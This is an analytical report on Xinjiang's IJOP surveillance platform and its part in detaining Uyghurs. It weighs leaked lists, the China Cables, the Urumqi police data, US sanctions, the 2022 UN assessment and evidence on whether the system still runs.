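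The platform had flagged most people on the list because of their relatives, their communications, or the people they travelled or stayed with. Many of the reasons match alerts in the app, such as going off-grid or using a phone registered to someone else. But officials also detained one man for not paying rent on his land, and others for being untrustworthy people "born after the 1980s". One woman was detained for visiting Kashgar once and spending a night in Hotan, both in 2013. Another man was detained because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and "let his wife wear a veil" in the early 2000s. No camera or phone record could have supplied that last entry, so somebody must have reported it or taken it from an old file. The platform's results therefore depended on such information as well as on its sensors.

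The list is the best available test of the Chinese authorities' claim that their predictive technology targets criminals "with precision". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions, a little over 200 people. Only a fifth of these people, or about 2 percent of the whole list, were detained for material they had downloaded or shared themselves. The rest were related to someone who had done so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The entries do not describe the material, so some of it may have been violent, but officials accused no one in these entries of committing, supporting or planning violence.

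The list covers only detainees from one part of one prefecture, so it can't show how many other people the platform flagged or how many of them officials cleared. Officials may also have put people suspected of serious violence in criminal detention instead, but there were probably too few of them to change the result much. In the week covered by Bulletin 14, Aksu's officials put 79 people in criminal detention and sent 1,306 to camps.

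Ethnicity predicts who is on the list better than any behaviour. Uyghurs make up 80 percent of the area's population, but Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Residents of other ethnicities presumably did the same things, such as changing their phones, travelling to Urumqi and falling behind with the rent.

A separate police programme in Urumqi was no more precise. It compared files on residents' phones with a master list of suspicious material, and Human Rights Watch later found matches on about 1,400 phones. More than 1,000 different files matched, and 57 percent of them appeared to be common Islamic religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran.

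### Beijing's reply and the evidence that the leaks are genuine

China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" in a statement to the Guardian, one of ICIJ's partners. It said no such documents, orders or detention camps existed. According to the embassy, there had been thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 but none in the three years since. It also said trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed" and that they could go home regularly.

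According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, the files reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. The exiles had an obvious interest in exposing the camps, which is a reason for care, and ICIJ had several experts examine the documents. James Mulvenon, who was better qualified to judge the documents' authenticity than the IJOP's technology, said that the files matched the official templates in every respect. Two people who had seen Zhu's signature before were certain that the signature in the files was his. Zhu did not respond to ICIJ's questions.

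The China Cables include a November 2017 manual for running the camps, which sorts detainees into three levels of strictness. The Aksu List, an independent source, mentions three levels under similar names, and it reached Radio Free Asia about a year before ICIJ published the manual. A forger of either document would have had to guess the system correctly or know it from the inside. Together with the evidence involving Ms. T's sister, this match makes fabrication very unlikely.

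The embassy's second argument, that the measures stopped terrorism, does not depend on whether the leaks are genuine. Attacks may well have become rarer, but the authorities were also building thousands of police posts and recruiting tens of thousands of officers at the time, so a fall in attacks would not show that the camps had caused it. Nor does the Aksu List suggest that the camps held people who would otherwise have carried out attacks. The manual allowed detainees out only for illness and other special circumstances, under guard. According to the Aksu List, officials let some sick detainees and a breastfeeding woman go home, and took them back once they had recovered.

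### Software, quotas and orders

In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch interviewed an official who had helped to operate the IJOP. The official said they first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos, taking part in riots, or giving money to or receiving it from the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a militant group. Then officials received quotas and "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy. They accused all of these people of extremism. The camps ran out of room, so the authorities built more. This is one anonymous person's account, but ICIJ cites later reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults.

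The official also said that when the system first came into use, the police and the village committee detained anyone an official marked as suspicious, but that officials later rarely marked anyone. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. When he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. They had too many tasks to do them all properly, and the official was unsure whether they had changed their behaviour out of conscience or exhaustion.

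Other police data had similar problems. The Intercept found that authorities in Urumqi were trying to weed out "filler", worthless tips that police and residents submitted to raise their totals. In one week of 2018, officers in the city's Qidaowan precinct searched the phones of 2,057 people and scanned 935 faces. They found no suspects but still filed 237 intelligence reports.

The platform seems to have mainly influenced whom officials investigated. Without it, they would probably never have learned of four calls to Ms. T, and nobody could have sorted through 1.87 million Zapya users by hand. Orders and quotas had more influence than the platform on how many people they detained. Under the bulletins, officials had to detain anyone they could not clear and report back within a few days. The bulletins also included Zhu's demands for more intensive checks. Quotas gave officials a reason to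 detain people even when the platform contained nothing incriminating about them.

The differences between prefectures suggest the same thing. Officials sent 75 percent of the people flagged in Hotan to camps, and 28 percent of those flagged in Kizilsu. Hotan put 542 people in criminal detention, while Kashgar, where five times as many people were flagged, listed none. The people flagged may have had different tags, and Kizilsu may have been slower to finish its checks, but local decisions probably explain part of the difference. The official's account is stronger evidence. According to the official, the arrests lasted until mid-2018, and the platform kept sending tasks afterward, but officials had largely stopped treating them as grounds for detention.

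Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of detainees the IJOP picked out. The title of the Aksu spreadsheet suggests that officials kept a separate list of these people, and therefore that other detainees were identified in other ways.

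## Later uses, sanctions and the state of knowledge, 2019 to 2026

The IJOP kept sending out tasks after the mass arrests ended in mid-2018, and the authorities found other uses for its data. Records from 2019 show how local officials decided which detainees could leave the camps. Government notices from the same period show that other departments checked people against the IJOP before giving them a job or benefit.

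### The Karakax List

The Karakax List is a 137-page table in which officials in Karakax, a county in Hotan Prefecture where nearly everyone is Uyghur, recorded whether particular detainees should be released. Asiye Abdulaheb, who had earlier leaked the China Cables, passed it to the researcher Adrian Zenz in late 2019. *The Karakax List* (Zenz 2020) dates the file to about June 2019. The file covers 311 people who had been in a camp and had a relative who had gone abroad and not come back. It contains details of about 2,800 adults, counting these people's families, neighbours and friends.

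Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a campaigning organisation in Washington. He draws sweeping conclusions from the list but authenticated it carefully, matching 337 of the people on it by ID number and name with local government files, official websites and a leaked company database. A forger would have needed many real ID numbers and detailed knowledge of camp procedure.

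The list mentions 484 people who had been in a camp. Zenz found a reason for the detention of all but 12 and sorted the reasons into eight overlapping categories. The most common was having too many children, and "IJOP push notification" came sixth, ahead only of formal crimes and links to people in prison. This ranking probably understates the platform's role, because a push notification is how a person came to official attention, while most of the other categories describe what the person had done. An official who received an alert about a foreign phone call could have recorded either the alert or the call as the reason.

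Many of the other entries could have been made without a computer. Officials listed 116 people as "untrustworthy", and for 88 of them this was effectively the only reason. Most of these entries refer to the decade in which the person was born, which anyone with the household register could have looked up.

The Aksu List, which names people the IJOP had picked out, also has a higher proportion of women, about half compared with a tenth of the detainees in Karakax. Perhaps local officials tended to choose male heads of household, while the platform's searches of calls and journeys caught both sexes. This is only a guess, because the lists come from different prefectures and cover different kinds of detainee.

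The IJOP's role in release decisions is harder to establish. The camp manual in the China Cables required officials to check the platform for new problems with detainees or their families before releasing anyone. Verdicts in the Karakax List recommend release because "no other issues" had arisen, which is consistent with such a check. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) notes that the list repeatedly mentions the IJOP, and concludes that the system helped officials choose both whom to detain and whom to keep in detention. The report gives no example of an alert that prolonged a detention, so its conclusion about whom to keep rests mainly on the manual.

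Officials' opinions of the detainee and the family seem to have counted for more. Family behaviour appears in about 60 percent of the verdicts. One detainee received five successive verdicts: release, continued study twice, release, and continued study. Officials cited the family's good behaviour as the reason for release both times, but at one point set it aside because the "family relationships are complicated". The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Ideological Transformation* (2020), a separate analysis of the same document, also found that local officials made and recorded the judgments.

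Three-quarters of the 311 were to be released or remain free, and another 13 percent were to leave after completing a minimum of one year. The remaining 12.5 percent had to stay or faced something harsher. This share was 25 percent among those originally detained for reasons related to religion. In Zenz's statistical model of age, foreign links, "untrustworthiness" and religion, only religion had a statistically significant effect, and the model explained little of the variation between cases.

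Each entry describes a "religious inheritance circle", meaning who had taught the detainee about Islam and how often the detainee prayed, fasted or went to the mosque. Much of this could only have come from people who had been inside the home. Work teams gathered such details on their visits and entered them in the IJOP app, and the same teams often had to investigate the alerts that followed. Zenz calls this relationship circular. A team's suspicion about a household could return to it as an alert that looked like independent evidence.

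Officials continued to assess people after their release, and sent one person back to a camp for fighting and failing to cooperate with inspections. At least 38 of the release verdicts specified work in an industrial park, and under one, the detainee could work there but was "not permitted to graduate".

### Jobs, benefits, factories and used cars

Government reports from 2018 and 2019 describe officials using IJOP data to screen applicants for police jobs and for public services such as poverty relief, and to choose model Party members. These uses meant that an alert could harm a person even if it didn't lead to a police visit. Human Rights Watch, which collected the reports, calls this mission creep. It gives no figures for how many people lost a job or a benefit as a result, and the reports may describe departments' plans as well as their actions.

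In Turpan, officials used the IJOP to select politically reliable people for labour transfers, a programme that sends groups of Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch describes the conditions as closely supervised and often coercive. A clean record could therefore lead to someone being sent away to work. The selection also used data from Physicals for All, a compulsory programme that collects medical data, but the IJOP itself did not necessarily hold the medical records.

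The authorities also connected the platform to databases of second-hand car sales. According to a notice from Xinjiang's commerce department, every car market in the region had card readers and cameras to check the identity of buyers and sellers, and sent the information to the traffic police. The department said the aim was to stop criminals from using second-hand cars. Up-to-date sales records would also spare officials some visits to drivers whom the platform had flagged only because they had just bought their cars.

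A January 2020 procurement document from Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region further east, is the only sign in these sources that the IJOP spread beyond Xinjiang. It records a contract for CETC, the IJOP's main contractor in Xinjiang, to build an "IJOP system" in Yinchuan for 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million at the time). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, a mostly Chinese-speaking Muslim people, and the authorities had been closing mosques and Arabic-language schools there since 2019. CETC did not answer questions from Human Rights Watch, which calls the evidence preliminary and says it is unclear how the system is used.

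The contract shows that CETC had a second customer for a system with the same name. It does not show that Yinchuan's police adopted the 36 suspicious person types or the rules about phones and petrol, or that their system exchanged data with the one in Xinjiang. A city could buy the software that joins records and use it for quite different purposes. But the distinctive name and shared supplier make it unlikely that the Yinchuan platform is a completely separate product.

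### Alerts in Urumqi

The leaked Urumqi police database gives the closest view of how police used the IJOP after the first round-ups. The Intercept found growing numbers of "pushes", the police's word for the platform's alerts, in documents from 2018 and 2019. One precinct received 40 in 2018, though it is unclear whether the document covers the whole year. In southern Xinjiang, the platform had sent out more than 24,000 names in one week of June 2017, but over a far larger area.

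More alerts did not necessarily mean more detentions. The police in Urumqi were struggling to find more people to detain because the authorities had already removed so many from the city in 2017. The official who had helped to operate the IJOP gave Human Rights Watch a consistent account.

The database also helps to explain how the IJOP got data from people's phones. Police at checkpoints made people plug their phones into inspection devices called "anti-terrorism swords". These copied contacts and messages and compared the phone's files with a list of forbidden items, and the results went into the IJOP. The authorities collected close to 11 million text messages over nearly two years and records of 11.8 million calls over a similar period. The Intercept does not say how much of this came from the swords and how much from phone companies or other sources.

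That link matters because Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) found common Islamic material among the files the police treated as suspicious. If the swords used the same master list, a recording of a Quran reading could have entered a person's IJOP record as a sign of extremism.

Police reports from 2017 mention residents who complained of being stopped for searches three times in one night, and others who switched to older phones to avoid the inconvenience. People who gave up their smartphones were one of the IJOP app's suspicious person types.

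A screenshot published by The Intercept shows what an officer might see at such a stop. A police phone had compared a face with stored photographs and found five possible matches, the best rated 95.58 percent. The record for that person carried the label "backflow prevention", a programme against dangerous ideas from abroad, with instructions to arrest the person immediately if the identity was correct and otherwise to collect information. Human Rights Watch had found very similar instructions in the IJOP app's code. The screenshot may come from a different program, since police phones also had a separate facial recognition app, but it shows that officers in Urumqi received such orders in practice.

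In another document, police planned a "physical checkup" of students returning to a medical institute for a new term, "using the IJOP platform", and would report any suspicious labels to the national security team. The Intercept takes this as evidence that the police used medical examinations. But the police may have meant only that they would look the students up in the IJOP, since the system attaches labels to people and the police complained in the same passage that they had no list of the students' names.

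Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the database, saw evidence that machine learning was becoming more important and that the IJOP was "starting to come online". Byler cited the rising number of alerts and the number of faces that police scanned in Qidaowan precinct. Facial recognition uses machine learning, but police used it there to identify people, and the central system could still have relied on simple rules to decide who was dangerous. The number of alerts could have risen with either machine learning or simple rules.

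### American sanctions

The United States has taken two main measures against the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which owns the IJOP. The first came in October 2019, when the Commerce Department added the bureau to its Entity List, along with 19 bodies under it and eight companies, including Hikvision and Megvii. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default for most items. The listing does not freeze assets or ban other business. The department cited repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance, but did not name the IJOP. A company's presence on the list, such as Megvii's, does not prove that it worked on the platform.

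In July 2020 the Treasury went further and imposed sanctions on the bureau, one current and one former head of the bureau, Chen Quanguo and Zhu Hailun, under an order on serious human rights abuse. The sanctions freeze any property they have under American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. This time the announcement named the IJOP, describing it as an AI-assisted system that had created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs and used surveillance data to determine who might be a threat. The authorities did collect biometric data on that scale, but Human Rights Watch had been unable to say whether the IJOP used it, and the Treasury published no evidence that it did. China responded within days with sanctions on several American politicians.

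The United States did not add CETC's Xinjiang subsidiary, which supplied the platform, to the Entity List until July 2021, almost five years after the first procurement notices. The listing spelled the company's name slightly differently. The Yinchuan contract came only three months after the police bureau's listing. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Millward and Peterson (2020) urged the American government to publish what it knew about Chinese surveillance companies' supply chains, to stop those companies from getting round the controls by finding alternatives.

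The timing makes it difficult to credit sanctions with any improvement in the camps. Detentions had peaked in 2017, and satellite images show that the fences and watchtowers at three camps in Karakax came down between January and June 2019, before either measure. The restrictions may have made American components more expensive or harder to obtain for companies such as Hikvision. They could have much less effect on a platform that Chinese firms had already built and installed, and a regional police force in China probably keeps little property in the United States.

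### The UN assessment and China's reply

The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. The office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, examined official documents, and concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may constitute crimes against humanity. It discussed surveillance in relation to the rights to privacy and freedom of movement, and called on China to review its security and counter-terrorism laws in the region. Campaign groups such as UNPO, which represents peoples without a state of their own, still cite the finding on crimes against humanity.

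The assessment's wording, "may constitute", leaves it to a court to decide whether anyone committed a crime, and China has no legal duty to carry out the recommendations. The assessment matters because the Chinese government could not dismiss the UN office that wrote it as easily as an exile group or a foreign government.

China dismissed the assessment. At its request, the UN human rights office published alongside it a long reply from the Xinjiang government's information office, which defends the measures as a lawful and successful fight against terrorism. In a covering note, China's diplomats in Geneva said the assessment rested on disinformation and lies invented by "anti-China forces". The reply discusses past attacks at length, but an attack in 2014 does not explain why a person needed to be investigated in 2017 for using someone else's phone. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council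 voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the assessment.

### Whether the IJOP still runs

Most later publications about Xinjiang are based on older records. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) analysed speeches, camp security rules and other material that a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files appeared in May 2022 but end in 2018. The Urumqi database and the Karakax List, which go up to 2019, contain the latest leaked records of the IJOP in use. The Yinchuan contract is a few months newer but concerns another region. The Associated Press's 2025 investigation of the software firm Landasoft also adds more about how the authorities built the system than about its present condition.

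The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021) may describe a slightly later stage. According to this article, a Communist Party commission in Urumqi sends "micro clues" to police and neighbourhood committees when someone has an unexpected visitor, drives another person's car, receives a call from abroad or uses a file-sharing app. These triggers closely resemble the IJOP's, and a work-team directive quoted by Zenz uses the same term for the platform's alerts, so the commission was probably passing on results from the IJOP. The article was published in October 2021 and uses the present tense, but its evidence could be older.

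The most recent witness is Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese former police officer who served in Hotan from 2014 until late 2023 and then fled the country. *Foreign Policy* published part of Zhang's testimony in April 2026 in *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*. Zhang said that in early 2023 local authorities received quotas for detaining Uyghurs for up to 15 days, and that officials looked for residents who had missed a flag-raising ceremony, refused a labour transfer or owned a pair of dumbbells in the previous ten years.

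Neither this article nor the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026) mentions the IJOP. A database that linked ten years of records to each ID number would have made such a search much easier. But village officials had always kept notes on who attended ceremonies and who refused work, and they could have filled a quota from those. Zhang's account is therefore weak evidence about the software, though it is good evidence that people were still detained for old and trivial offences after the camps, at least in one area.

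This later material contains no evidence of a decision to switch the platform off. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that the IJOP was supplying data to a larger government information system, so the authorities may have absorbed it into that system or renamed it. Ma Xingrui, who succeeded Chen Quanguo as Party secretary in December 2021, abolished the most visible police tactics, but data analysis is easier to hide than checkpoints and may have continued. These facts suggest that some version of the IJOP survived, but they do not establish that it is running in 2026.

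Older records may also have been destroyed. According to Zhang, the authorities ordered local security forces in early 2020 to destroy every file on the re-education camps. It is unknown whether the order covered the IJOP's servers. Zhang also said that county officials had been hiding the true number of detainees from their superiors, so even intact government records might understate the totals.
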